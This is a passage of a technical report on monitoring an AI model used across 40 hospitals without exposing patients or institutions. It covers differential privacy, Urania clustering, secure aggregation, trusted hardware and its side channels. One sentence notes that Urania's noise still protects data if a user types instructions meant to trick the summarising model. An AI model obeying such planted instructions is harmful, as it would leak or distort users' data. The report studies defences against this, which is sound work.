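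On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from Wegovy and two other products. The investigation had taken two and a half years, which included reviews of clinical trials and published studies as well as the query. The query covered only part of the original concern, because it measured self-harm but not suicidal thoughts.

OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), an international research community, has shown how quickly such a network can work. It uses its own common format, and in spring 2020 its network included 152 databases in 18 countries. That March it held an online event on Covid-19. According to Ryan (2020), 351 people from 30 countries took part over 88 hours. One of the projects examined hydroxychloroquine, a rheumatoid arthritis drug that doctors were trying against Covid-19.

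*Risk of hydroxychloroquine alone and in combination with azithromycin* (Lane, Weaver and colleagues, 2020) covered 956,374 hydroxychloroquine users in 14 databases from six countries. It found no additional short-term risk from hydroxychloroquine alone. Among people who also took the antibiotic azithromycin, the 30-day risk of cardiovascular death was about 2.2 times that of people who took hydroxychloroquine with a different antibiotic. According to the University of Oxford, the European Medicines Agency cited the study in a safety warning on 23 April, four weeks after the event began.

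Lane and colleagues analysed each database separately and combined the estimates only if they agreed reasonably well. A developer can't make this check if it receives only the total, with each hospital's count hidden. One hundred allergy omissions spread over 40 hospitals would look the same as 100 at two hospitals with an unusual note template, although the remedies would be very different. Requiring a minimum number of hospitals would catch the extreme case. The coordinator could also publish separate totals for groups of ten or so hospitals, although the counts in each would be smaller.

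### What AI customers lack

Medical records already contain codes for diagnoses and prescriptions, which makes a common format possible. Even so, Zoch and colleagues found that hospitals interpreted the same standards differently, and the team had to keep revising its programs to handle local exceptions. Only 9 of 14 hospitals could answer a question about regional differences, because some could not or were not allowed to add patients' postcodes. Conversations with an AI model have no such codes. A hospital's log doesn't show that an allergy was omitted until a classifier labels the conversation, so every hospital has to use the same classifier.

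This may be easier than it was for Sentinel in one respect, because all 40 hospitals run the same model and the developer could deliver the classifier and the list of categories with each update. Each hospital would still have to approve them. Some of the German hospitals required a long security review before running new open-source software, and all of them needed decisions from their own ethics and data-access committees. The three German studies took 13 months.

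Some hospitals will also fail to report. *Balancing Accuracy and Privacy in Federated Queries of Clinical Data Repositories* describes large clinical networks as fragile, with several sites typically failing to answer even simple requests for counts. If five of the 40 hospitals missed a month, the expected number of allergy omissions would fall from 100 to about 88, even if the model had not changed. Hospitals should also send their total number of conversations so the developer can calculate a rate.

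The FDA also pays Sentinel's data partners to take part, as Abbott explains in *The Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons*. According to TriNetX, a health-data company, an earlier five-year contract to run Sentinel's operations centre and develop an innovation centre was worth up to $220 million. The 40 hospitals would need much less money, but if each spent 27 hours a month reviewing clusters and checking summaries, the total would be 1,080 hours a month, or about seven full-time jobs. A developer might have to pay for this work or offer the hospitals a cheaper licence in return.

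The FDA's legal position was somewhat similar to an AI developer's. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could reach data on 100 million people by July 2012, but it provided no funding and did not require insurers or hospitals to share anything. The FDA had to persuade them, and it did so partly by involving them in the design and letting them keep control of their data. The European Union's code of practice similarly commits an AI developer to monitoring but does not oblige the developer's customers to report.

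But unlike the FDA, which is a public regulator, an AI developer is a supplier with a commercial interest in the results. Abbott notes that hospitals and insurers may hesitate to share data that could expose their shortcomings, such as a high rate of complications. A hospital might also fear that a patient's lawyer would ask how many allergy omissions it had counted and what it had done about them. Withholding the count from the developer would not remove that risk, because the hospital would still have it on file.

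## Choosing a privacy guarantee and whom it protects

Published totals can leak information about one person even when they are all well above a minimum-size threshold. Suppose the 40 hospitals report that allergy omissions affected 100 users last month. A nurse then asks her hospital to delete her data, and a recount gives 99. Both totals are above a minimum of 50, but anyone who knows about the deletion can infer from the difference that the nurse had a faulty summary. The hospitals could refuse to publish two totals that differ by so little, but they would then have to compare every new report with all the earlier ones, and they still couldn't know what else a reader might have found out.

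Differential privacy protects the nurse by adding random noise to each total. If the published numbers were 101 and 98, or 99 and 100, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from her. The hospitals have to decide how much noise to add, who should add it, and whether it should hide one conversation, one user or a whole hospital.

### What ε and δ mean

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them contains the nurse's data. Let M be the procedure, including its random noise, that turns a dataset into a published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

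Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding the nurse's data can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. A result that had a 10% chance without her data would have at most a 27% chance with it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her data was in the count could be at most 73% sure after reading the report.

This limit applies to any adversary who sees the output (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026, *CLIOPATRA*). It doesn't hide general facts. If the report shows that the model often leaves out allergies, a reader may suspect that it did so for this nurse, but would suspect the same even if she had never contributed any data.

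The other number, δ, allows for rare failures. With 40,000 users and δ = 1/40,000, the definition would permit a method with a 1 in 40,000 chance of publishing each user's data in full. On average, that would expose one user per report. So δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of users.

The simplest way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism. It depends on the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one person's data can change the result. The mechanism adds a random number x from a distribution with this density:

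(1/2b) · e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε

Moving this curve sideways by Δ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε, so the definition holds with δ = 0. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 · b. One nurse can change the number of affected users by at most 1, so Δ = 1, and at ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4.

Each further report about the same people weakens their protection. Under the basic composition rule, the values of ε add up, so monthly reports at ε = 1 come to ε = 12 over a year. Since e^12 is about 163,000, that total sets hardly any limit in the worst case. To keep the whole year at ε = 1, the hospitals could use only ε = 1/12 for each report, which would make the noise 12 times as large. More precise accounting methods mainly help with many releases at a small ε each, and would barely lower the total for 12 releases at ε = 1.

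Composition also matters within a single month. If the hospitals publish 20 counts and one user could appear in all of them, each count gets ε = 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of about 28. If each user can appear in only one count, the standard deviation stays at about 1.4 for each, because removing a user changes only one count.

### Conversations, users and patients

The unit of privacy is whatever separates D from D′. It could be one conversation, everything from one user, or everything from one customer. A small ε can be misleading if the unit is also small. Each user in the hospital example has about 50 conversations a month, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per conversation is only ε = 50 per user. Likewise, ε = 1 per user is ε = 1,000 for a hospital with 1,000 users, which is no protection.

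Patients are harder to protect, as they were with thresholds. If ten nurses and doctors ask about Margaret Hale, a guarantee of ε = 1 per user gives her only ε = 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. A hospital could instead treat the patient as the unit by grouping conversations that contain the same record number, but some conversations won't contain one, and some will concern several patients. It might be more practical to estimate how many staff usually ask about one patient and choose a smaller ε per user accordingly.

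### How Urania writes private summaries

It is easy to add noise to a count, but there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to give Clio a formal guarantee for this reason. Google's Urania, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, introduced, avoids the problem by adding noise earlier, before a language model writes the descriptions:

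1. A language model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and a smaller model turns the summary into an embedding. A private version of k-means then computes cluster centres from the embeddings, with enough noise to limit the influence of any one conversation. It outputs only the centres, not the list of conversations in each cluster.
2. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, counts the conversations in each cluster and adds noise to the counts. It skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold.
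3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a set list of about 200. Urania counts how often the model picked each keyword, adds noise to those counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
4. A language model writes a name and a two-sentence description of the cluster from these keywords alone.

The centres, sizes and keyword counts each use some of the privacy budget, and the total ε is the sum of their three ε values. Adding clusters doesn't increase the budget that the keyword counts use, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster. But one conversation can change five keyword counts, so each count needs five times as much noise. If the keyword step has ε = 1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 7, so a keyword that the model picked for only two or three conversations will not stand out.

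The nurse's conversation might add 1 to the counts for "discharge summary" and "medication". Margaret Hale's name cannot reach the description through the keywords, because it isn't on the list.

Three of Clio's four privacy layers, by contrast, depend on a model following its instructions. At worst, Urania's model could write a misleading summary of the nurse's conversation and pick five bad keywords. That would still move only one embedding and change five counts by 1 each, which the noise already masks. The same is true if a user types instructions meant to trick the model.

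The model that writes the descriptions cannot weaken the guarantee either. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, attribute this to a property called post-processing: once a result is private, any further work on it stays equally private, provided that nobody goes back to the data. Hospital staff could therefore review and edit Urania's descriptions without permission to see patient data. (They would still need permission to check the descriptions against the conversations.)

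The guarantee depends on how the hospital sets up the software. The keyword list must come from public data or from a private procedure with its own share of ε. The model in the early steps must process each conversation separately, so that one conversation cannot affect the summary of another. Fine-tuning the model on the same conversations would also undermine the guarantee, because the model itself could reveal some of their content.

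### What Urania loses

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared it with a simplified version of Clio that has no formal guarantee, and measured how many of that version's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. They also asked a language model which of the two summaries better described a conversation. The values of ε here include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list:

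| Total ε | Topics that Urania also found | Comparisons in which the judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without any noise, Urania found 91% of the topics, so most of the loss comes from the noise rather than the use of keywords. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the private clustering, which produces fewer usable centres as ε falls and puts some far from any conversations. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to about 300 at ε = 5.

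The setting with the best coverage also has a very weak formal guarantee, since e^17 is about 24 million. Real attacks may achieve much less than this worst case allows. A simple attack that Liu and colleagues tried did little better than guessing.

The judge's preference for Urania is hard to trust. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that a human might notice this loss of detail more readily than a model. When they asked a model to score each summary separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

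A better keyword list might help a hospital. Liu and colleagues held the noise settings for clustering and keywords fixed, and coverage varied between 45% and 59% depending on how they built the list. Clinicians could write their own list, with terms such as "allergy" and "missing information", without increasing ε, as long as they didn't take the terms from the conversations.

More data helps too, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM …*, used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. They report a total ε of at most 0.04. They drew a random sample as a further protection, sorted it into about 800 clusters, and dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. They also used Urania to answer 21 yes-or-no questions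 about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to remove an object, and reported the answers only as percentages for each cluster.

Those clusters averaged about 2,500 conversations. Even if a single count used the whole ε of 0.04, its noise would have a standard deviation of about 35, which is small next to 2,500 but large next to a hospital's cluster of 150. The 40 hospitals together have about as many conversations as the Gemini study, but each has only 50,000, so Urania would probably work much better on their pooled data than at a single hospital.

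The figure of 0.04 also needs careful reading because Urania protects each conversation separately. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work. To guarantee ε = 5 to a hospital user with 50 conversations, Urania would have to run at ε = 0.1 per conversation, far below any setting they tested.

### Measuring fixed concepts

Urania's clusters, like Clio's, are hard to compare from one month to the next. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes choosing concepts in advance, from public data or data set aside for the purpose. In the main experiments, software gives each text weights for up to three concepts, totaling at most 1. It sums each concept's weights across all texts, adds noise to the totals, and gives a language model the ten largest. Razeghi calls these ten concepts and their noisy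 totals a semantic plan.

The method can also protect a whole user. It adds up all of one user's weights into a list of totals, z, and scales the list down if its sum, ‖z‖₁, exceeds a limit B:

z → B · z / max(B, ‖z‖₁)

If each user's contribution is capped at B = 1, a nurse with 50 conversations has no more influence than a nurse with one. The Laplace noise then has scale b = B/ε, however many conversations a user has.

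Differential privacy does not stop a language model from misreporting accurate numbers, for example by naming the wrong concept as the most common, so Razeghi also uses a separate program to check each concept, number and comparison in the summary against the plan. If the summary fails, the model tries again, and after a fixed number of failures the system uses a standard template. Because the retries use only the plan, they consume no extra ε, but they also cannot show whether the plan describes the conversations well.

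There is only weak evidence that the method produces better summaries. Razeghi tested it on consumer complaints, Amazon beauty-product reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews, not on chatbot conversations. A language model scored summaries produced at ε = 1 per text for faithfulness to the released numbers. They averaged between 4.67 and 5 out of 5, compared with 3.67 to 4 for a system modelled on Urania. But the Urania-style summaries scored as well or better for insight, and each average covers only three summaries. A simpler method, which adds noise to counts of preset categories, matched or beat the semantic plans on faithfulness in all three collections. It may be enough for a hospital that already has a good list of categories.

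The ten-concept limit would also remove the allergy omissions, which appear in only 100 of 2 million conversations. The hospitals could instead publish the totals for all the concepts, which uses no additional ε in the version of the method that adds noise to every total. They would also need to count each omission as 1, because a conversation that splits its weight between "discharge summary" and "missing allergy" adds less than 1 to each total.

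*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed and discovered categories. A language model generates categories from the conversations, and the system keeps those that pass a noisy threshold. Rare categories may fail, so another model generates additional ones from general knowledge, without access to the conversations. For a medical dataset, it might well generate "missing allergy" even if such omissions were too rare to pass the threshold.

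SHIP then publishes an artificial table with approximately the same statistics as the real data. An analyst could use it to check whether omissions are more common in discharge summaries than in referral letters, and further questions would use no more ε. On WildChat, a public collection of conversations, SHIP's accuracy on factual questions was on average 12.7 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. However, SHIP divides its budget for building categories equally among all the attributes and levels of detail. With ten attributes and three levels, each step gets a thirtieth of that budget, which makes its noise about 5.5 times as large as it would be with the whole budget.

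### Who should add the noise

When the hospitals protect each user at ε = 1, the size of their error depends greatly on who adds the noise. In the earlier example, allergy omissions affected 100 of 40,000 users.

If the noise goes into the pooled total once, the sensitivity is 1 and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4.

Suppose each of the 40 hospitals adds noise with a variance of 2 to its own count before sending it. The variances add up to 80, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √80, or about 9.

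The noise can also come from each user's own device, through a method called randomised response. The device gives the true answer to "were you affected?" with probability p = e/(1 + e), about 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise. One answer is then e times as likely as the other, as ε = 1 requires. If nobody were affected, about 10,758 of the 40,000 devices would still answer yes. With 100 affected users the expected number is about 10,804, only 46 more. To turn the 46 back into 100, an analyst divides by 2p − 1, or about 0.46, which also magnifies the random variation:

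√(40,000 · p · (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) ≈ 89 / 0.46 ≈ 190

The noise grows considerably if the hospitals want to keep the whole year at ε = 1:

| Who adds the noise | Standard deviation at ε = 1 a month | Standard deviation at ε = 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One system, to the pooled total | 1.4 | 17 |
| Each of the 40 hospitals | 9 | 107 |
| Each of the 40,000 users | 190 | 2,400 |

Even without added noise, a monthly count of 100 varies by about 10 through chance. Adding noise of 1.4 makes almost no difference, and noise of 9 is still acceptable. The classifier's false alarms could easily cause more uncertainty than this noise. If an update doubled the count to 200, the developer would see the change with either amount of noise. With randomised response, the developer would need to average about 30 months before the update and 30 months after it to see the same change, and every month would use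 another ε = 1.

Hospital users have little reason to accept so much noise, since their conversations are already on the hospital's machines. It makes more sense for each hospital to add noise to its own counts, or for noise to be added once to the combined total. Adding it once is much more accurate over a year, but it requires combining the exact counts without anyone seeing them. This could be done with cryptography, as in VaultDB, or with protected hardware of the kind Google uses for its Recorder app.

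### Apple's noise on the device

Adding noise on each device suits a company that has a very large number of users and doesn't want to receive their raw data. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* explains that devices add the noise before they send anything, so Apple's servers never receive the raw data. Because repeated reports from one person could reveal that person's data despite the noise, Apple also sets a privacy budget for each report and strictly limits the number of reports per user. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes an earlier system of this kind that reached hundreds of millions of users.

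In 2025 Apple described how it applies the approach to Apple Intelligence, its collection of AI features. One feature, Genmoji, makes an emoji from a written request such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of a request. A device may answer truthfully, name a different fragment at random, or report no match. Apple adds enough randomness that it can't discover a term until hundreds of people have used it. Only users who have agreed to share device analytics take part, and Apple doesn't link the answers to an IP address or account.

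This doesn't work well for longer texts such as emails, so Apple uses a different method for them. It has a language model write many artificial emails on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends their embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a sample of the user's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal showing which artificial email is closest. Apple learns which artificial emails are picked most often overall and can write variations on them, such as an invitation to play football, for another round. It uses the results to train or test its models without collecting anyone's emails.

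The number of users makes a large difference here. In the hospital example, the problem affects 1 user in 400. With yes-or-no randomised response at ε = 1, about 3.7 million users would be needed for it to reach five times the standard deviation of the noise. Apple may need more or fewer, because it chooses among many fragments and doesn't state the ε for these features.

A developer could adapt Apple's artificial-email method for hospitals by writing artificial conversations and having each hospital count how many of its real conversations most resemble each one. This would probably work for common topics, but it would be less useful for allergy omissions, because a discharge summary that leaves out an allergy may have nearly the same embedding as one that includes it. Apple also designed its method to find popular requests and keep rare ones hidden, whereas a developer looking for failures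 often needs the rare ones.

### Protecting a whole hospital

A guarantee for each user does not protect the hospital. If the noise on the total is only 1.4, someone who knows the counts from 39 hospitals can work out the remaining hospital's count to within a few cases. A hospital that worries about lawsuits or bad publicity may want the published total to look much the same whether or not it took part.

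The unit of privacy then becomes the hospital. One hospital could have between 0 and 1,000 affected users, so the sensitivity is 1,000. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 1,000, or about 1,400, which makes a count of 100 meaningless.

The hospitals can reduce this noise by capping their contributions. If no hospital may report more than 5 affected users, the sensitivity falls to 5 and the standard deviation to about 7. With the cases spread evenly, most hospitals have fewer than 5 in a month, so the cap lowers the total only from 100 to about 98. If each hospital added its own noise, so that even the system computing the total never saw an exact count, the standard deviation with the same cap would be about 45.

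A low cap can hide an increase in failures, though. If an update doubles the failure rate, many hospitals will have more than 5 cases, and the capped total will be about 165 instead of 200. With a cap of 10, the total would lose only about one of the 200 cases, but the noise would rise to about 14. That seems better here, since the developer mainly wants to notice increases. The hospitals should choose the cap from earlier tests or general expectations, because a cap based on the current month's counts would reveal something about those counts.

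The relative error also falls as more hospitals join. With a cap of 5 and 400 hospitals instead of 40, the expected count would be about 1,000, but the noise would still have a standard deviation of 7. A developer with only a dozen customers would expect about 30 cases, with the same noise.

The cap loses much more information when the cases are concentrated. Suppose an unusual note template causes 100 omissions at one hospital and none elsewhere. With a cap of 5, the hospital reports 5, and noise of 7 makes that impossible to distinguish from zero. A higher cap would include more of the cases but require more noise, because the guarantee is meant to hide what happens at any single hospital. The developer would learn about the template only if the hospital chose to report the problem separately.

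## Adding up reports without seeing any single one

The total for the 40 hospitals is most accurate when noise is added to it only once. But then someone has to add up the exact counts, and a hospital that had three allergy omissions last month may not want the developer or anyone else to see that number. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to reveal the sum of many reports without revealing any single report. Alternatively, the counts can be added up in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to read.

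### Masks that cancel out

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, had 3, 0 and 4 omissions. Before reporting, each pair agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 999, called a mask. A and B agree on 417, A and C on 902, and B and C on 58. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. Each hospital then divides its result by 1,000 and keeps only the remainder. A gets 3 + 417 + 902 = 1,322, which becomes 322, and B gets 0 − 417 + 58 = −359, which becomes 641.

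| Hospital | Count | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 + 417 + 902 = 1,322 | 322 |
| B | 0 | 0 − 417 + 58 = −359 | 641 |
| C | 4 | 4 − 902 − 58 = −956 | 44 |

The coordinator adds 322, 641 and 44 to get 1,007. The remainder after dividing by 1,000 is 7, which is the correct total. Each mask was added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel.

No one can learn anything about hospital A from 322 alone, because the masks make every possible count equally likely to produce that number. B and C could unmask A's count by working with the coordinator, but they could find it anyway by subtracting their own counts from the total. With 40 hospitals, all 39 others would have to cooperate to find one hospital's count.

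Real software would generate new masks every month from secret keys that each pair of hospitals sets up once. A hospital with 20 categories would send 20 masked numbers. The method works for anything the coordinator only needs to add, including conversation counts, the 1s and 0s that show whether a hospital has any cases, and the sums of embeddings in federated clustering. It can't combine written descriptions.

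If C's server fails and its report is missing, the coordinator has 322 + 641 = 963, which is meaningless because it still includes the masks shared with C. A and B could reveal those two masks, 902 and 58, and the coordinator could subtract them to get A and B's combined count, 3. But if C's message then arrived late, the coordinator could use the same masks to read C's count. Published protocols prevent this with an additional mask and more rounds of messages. Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation on phones, and Gascón and Raykova say that the need to keep phones online through several rounds has limited its use. Hospital servers are easier to keep online, but a few of the 40 will probably still miss a month.

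Masks also let each hospital add much less noise than a readable count would need, because only the total needs protection. At ε = 1, each hospital can add noise with a fortieth of the variance, which gives the total's noise a standard deviation of about 1.4 instead of 9. Since the counts are whole numbers, a hospital's share of the noise would nearly always be 0, and in an average month only about one hospital in 40 would change its count. The hospitals do have to trust one another to add their shares. If ten left theirs out, the standard deviation would fall to about 1.2.

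The main weakness for this purpose is that the coordinator sees the total even when it is below the minimum. To drop a small total before anyone reads it, the hospitals need more elaborate cryptography, as in VaultDB, or a computer that can keep the total secret.

### Protected hardware and attestation

Cloud providers now rent out trusted execution environments as confidential virtual machines, which run on certain AMD and Intel processors. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the processor encrypts data whenever it leaves the chip for the machine's memory, and blocks the provider's own software from reading that memory. The provider can still switch the machine off.

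Encryption doesn't help if the provider runs a different program from the one it promised. Attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of which software is running, allows the sender to check:

1. When the protected machine starts, the processor records a fingerprint of its firmware, operating system and program. Changing any of the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key unique to that chip.
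3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys, and the signed record vouches for the public one.
4. The sender verifies the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, and encrypts its data with the public key. Only the program inside the protected machine can decrypt it.

A fingerprint is just a long number, so somebody also has to connect it to code that people can inspect. Google publishes the source code of its privacy-critical programs and makes sure that anyone who compiles it gets the same fingerprint.

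The sender has to trust the company that made the processor instead of the company that operates the machine. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the two companies are independent and do not collude.

### How Google analyses Recorder transcripts

Google uses protected hardware to classify text as well as to add up numbers. Its Recorder app transcribes and summarises recordings on Pixel phones, and the developers wanted to know whether people were recording business meetings, reminders or notes to themselves. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe how they find out:

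1. A phone whose user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone" selects some transcripts. It obtains a public key from a key service, which itself runs in a trusted execution environment.
2. The phone checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and the processing steps that Google wants to run. Because the log is public, Google can't show different phones different versions without outsiders being able to notice.
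3. The phone encrypts the transcripts, attaches the list of permitted steps and uploads them.
4. A protected machine asks the key service for the decryption key. The service checks the machine's attestation and releases the key only if its software is on the list.
5. Inside the protected machine, Gemma 3 4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, assigns each transcript to a topic. Google resets the model's internal state after every upload so that one person's text can't affect the next result.
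6. Another program limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the topics and adds noise. Google receives only these differentially private totals.

The key service also records which uploads a program has already used. Without this record, Google could run the same analysis many times and average out the noise. Google could not erase the record by restarting the service, because a restart would also destroy the decryption keys.

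Google reports ε = 1 for the chart of topics it published. Lagzdin and Ramage describe this as protection for each user, but according to Cheu and colleagues, in October 2025 the system protected each upload separately. The two kinds of protection are equivalent only if each person uploads once in the period. Cheu and colleagues plan to have the protected machine regroup uploads by user before it adds the noise.

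The system also sets its contribution limits automatically. To keep the limits from revealing anything, Google uses a random portion of the uploads to make a noisy estimate of the 83rd percentile of contributions, then applies that estimate as the limit for the rest. Each upload goes into only one of the two calculations, so ε stays at 1.

Google could also use the model inside the protected machine to grade the app's output, for example on the accuracy of a summary. In the allergy example, the model could compare each discharge summary with the notes and count omissions that no nurse had pointed out. But the published chart shows only topics, so it is weak evidence that developers can find faults this way.

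The hardware limits how well the model can grade. Tandon reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, slides for a June 2026 USENIX conference talk, that Google ran this work entirely on ordinary processors, in batches of up to about 100,000 inputs. At that size, the 2 million conversations from the 40 hospitals would need 20 batches a month. Speed and memory limits make models with more than 20 billion parameters difficult to use. Google plans to add graphics chips and its own AI chips with similar protection, which would also make differentially private clustering possible. Until then, a hospital that can run a 27-billion-parameter model on its own desktop computer may be able to classify its conversations more accurately than Google's protected machines could.

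Outsiders can't verify what Google asks the model. Cheu and colleagues leave the prompt out of the published list of steps because the noise protects each upload whatever the prompt is. That is reasonable for a phone user but less so for a hospital, because a developer could switch from asking about allergy omissions to asking about mistakes by hospital staff. The noise would still protect each user, but the totals might embarrass the hospital. A hospital should therefore insist that the permitted steps include the exact prompt.

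Google's newest system goes part of the way towards this. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), its published policy contains the whole Python program that will process the data. The operator can still load some settings and private processing rules while the program runs, but outsiders can inspect how the program uses them. Google built the system to train models for Gboard. Phones used to calculate changes to the model and send those, but now they upload encrypted training data. Daly and colleagues report faster training and better accuracy with a smaller privacy budget.

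In 2024 Google adopted a definition of federated learning based on participants' control over their data instead of where each calculation happens, so "federated" no longer means that raw data stays where it was created. In both the Recorder and the new Gboard systems, encrypted raw data leaves the phone, whereas a hospital that classifies its own conversations sends only counts.

### Why Google added cryptography

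Even if protected hardware keeps the contents of its memory hidden, its operator may still be able to see how much memory a program uses, when it sends messages and how long they are. If these depend on the data, they can reveal something about it. Such indirect leaks are called side channels.

Differential privacy doesn't automatically cover side channels, because it limits what the published result reveals and a side channel is an additional, unplanned result. Cheu and colleagues acknowledged that their system did not yet protect against side channels. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (March 2026), Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues described several that a hypothetical insider at Google could use to get around the noise. Google now adds a random amount of padding to messages to obscure their length. For memory use, the researchers propose randomising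 when the program requests more space. They leave four other side channels, including message timing, to future research.

The processor makers largely leave this problem to software developers. Zhang and colleagues found leaks in three kinds of privacy software, including a Google program for finding common items across many phones. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to Intel's hardware. In its response, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that developers can prevent such attacks by following its programming guidelines. AMD says in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that the techniques are already known and fall outside what its protection covers. Neither response helps a hospital much, since the hospital would have to judge whether the developer's programmers had followed the advice.

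Google's May 2026 system, which Gascón and Raykova introduced, keeps the hardware protection but no longer relies on it alone. Each phone encrypts its numbers before sending them, and the server adds them up while they are still encrypted. The idea resembles the hospitals' masks. Leaving out the small random errors that make the real scheme secure, phone i encrypts its number xᵢ using a secret key kᵢ and a public value a:

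cᵢ = a · kᵢ + xᵢ

The server adds up all the encrypted numbers:

Σᵢ cᵢ = a · Σᵢ kᵢ + Σᵢ xᵢ

Anyone who knows the sum of the keys can recover the sum of the numbers, but not any single xᵢ. No single phone holds the sum of the keys. Small committees of phones each hold part of what the server needs to unlock the total, and the total already includes noise when the server unlocks it. Even someone who read all of the protected machine's memory would not find an individual phone's number.

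The protocol appears to be Willow, which Daly and colleagues name as the successor to Google's earlier secure aggregation. An ordinary phone sends one message and can then disconnect, but *DisAgg* (2026), a paper on a rival method, notes that Willow's committee needs two rounds of messages for setup and two for decryption. Among 40 hospitals, a few would have to stay reachable while the rest sent one message each. Another protocol, *OPA* (2024), needs no setup and only one message per round from each participant, including committee members.

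Outside experts should review a cryptographic protocol before hospitals rely on it, because its security proof can have gaps. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) identifies and closes one in Willow's proof. It also proposes a version of Willow in which the committee needs less than a second to verify that the server has added everything correctly for 8 million participants. In Willow itself, this check takes more work as the number of participants grows, but the extra speed hardly matters for 40 hospitals.

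Google plans to use the new system for SafetyCore, the Android service behind warnings about unwanted content. Engineers want to estimate how often its detectors are right and adjust the threshold for giving a warning. A phone can easily count its warnings, but checking whether they were correct requires other evidence, and Gascón and Raykova don't specify what that will be. Phones could count how often users dismiss the warnings, although people may also dismiss correct ones.

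The system computes sums, and Google is exploring what else it could support. A server can't run Gemma on the encrypted numbers, so each phone has to do any classification before sending its numbers. Bell-Clark and colleagues consider this a serious limit of such protocols, because a phone can't run a large model. The limit matters much less for a hospital that already runs a large model.

### Which customers could accept each design

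The designs differ most in what a failure would expose. If someone broke the protection around a Recorder-style system, they could read conversations. If someone broke the protection around masked counts, they would learn how many allergy omissions one hospital had. The last two rows of this table are proposals for self-hosted deployments, and the masked-count row adapts what Google does with phones:

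| Design | What leaves the customer | What a failure could expose | Customers it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder-style analysis | Encrypted conversations | Conversations | Hosted customers, and small ones that can't run a classifier |
| Masked counts | Numbers that look random | One customer's counts | Connected hospitals and banks |
| Counts added in protected hardware | Encrypted counts | One customer's counts | Connected customers that also want a pooled minimum |
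| Reviewed table | Readable counts with noise | Nothing beyond the table | Air-gapped sites |

Recorder-style analysis is easiest to justify when the conversations already pass through the developer's servers. A business customer with a zero-retention contract sends its text there anyway, so analysing the text in protected hardware before deleting it would add relatively little risk, though the contract would still have to allow the analysis.

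A hospital that hosts its own model partly to keep conversations on its network may have rules against sending them elsewhere, even encrypted. Its lawyers would also have to consider the risk that someone copies the encrypted files and finds a way to read them years later. Google's key service erases old keys, but Cheu and colleagues note that outsiders can't verify that it does so on time. A small clinic might still prefer this design to running a classifier on its own machines, if its rules allow it.

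For the 40 hospitals, the best option is probably to classify locally and add up the counts in protected hardware. The hospitals could approve a program that adds noise once and releases the result only if the total is at least 50 and at least ten hospitals have a case. Masks alone can't do this, because the coordinator would see the total before checking it. If the hardware leaked, it would expose only counts.

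Some customers will care more about protecting the institution than about protecting any one conversation. *From Pilots to Production* (2026), which discusses AI training across institutions, says that the protected unit is often an institution rather than a record. A bank that didn't want competitors to learn its failure rate would need enough noise in the published total to hide its entire contribution, because neither masks nor protected hardware changes what that total reveals.

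### Exporting counts from an air-gapped site

An air-gapped hospital can't fetch keys, answer a coordinator or join several rounds of messages, but it could export a small table every month. The table might have one number for each of 20 categories, with the month, the number of conversations and the versions of the model and classifier at the top. A member of staff would review the table, which is easy with 20 numbers and familiar labels, then copy it to a disk and carry it to a connected machine.

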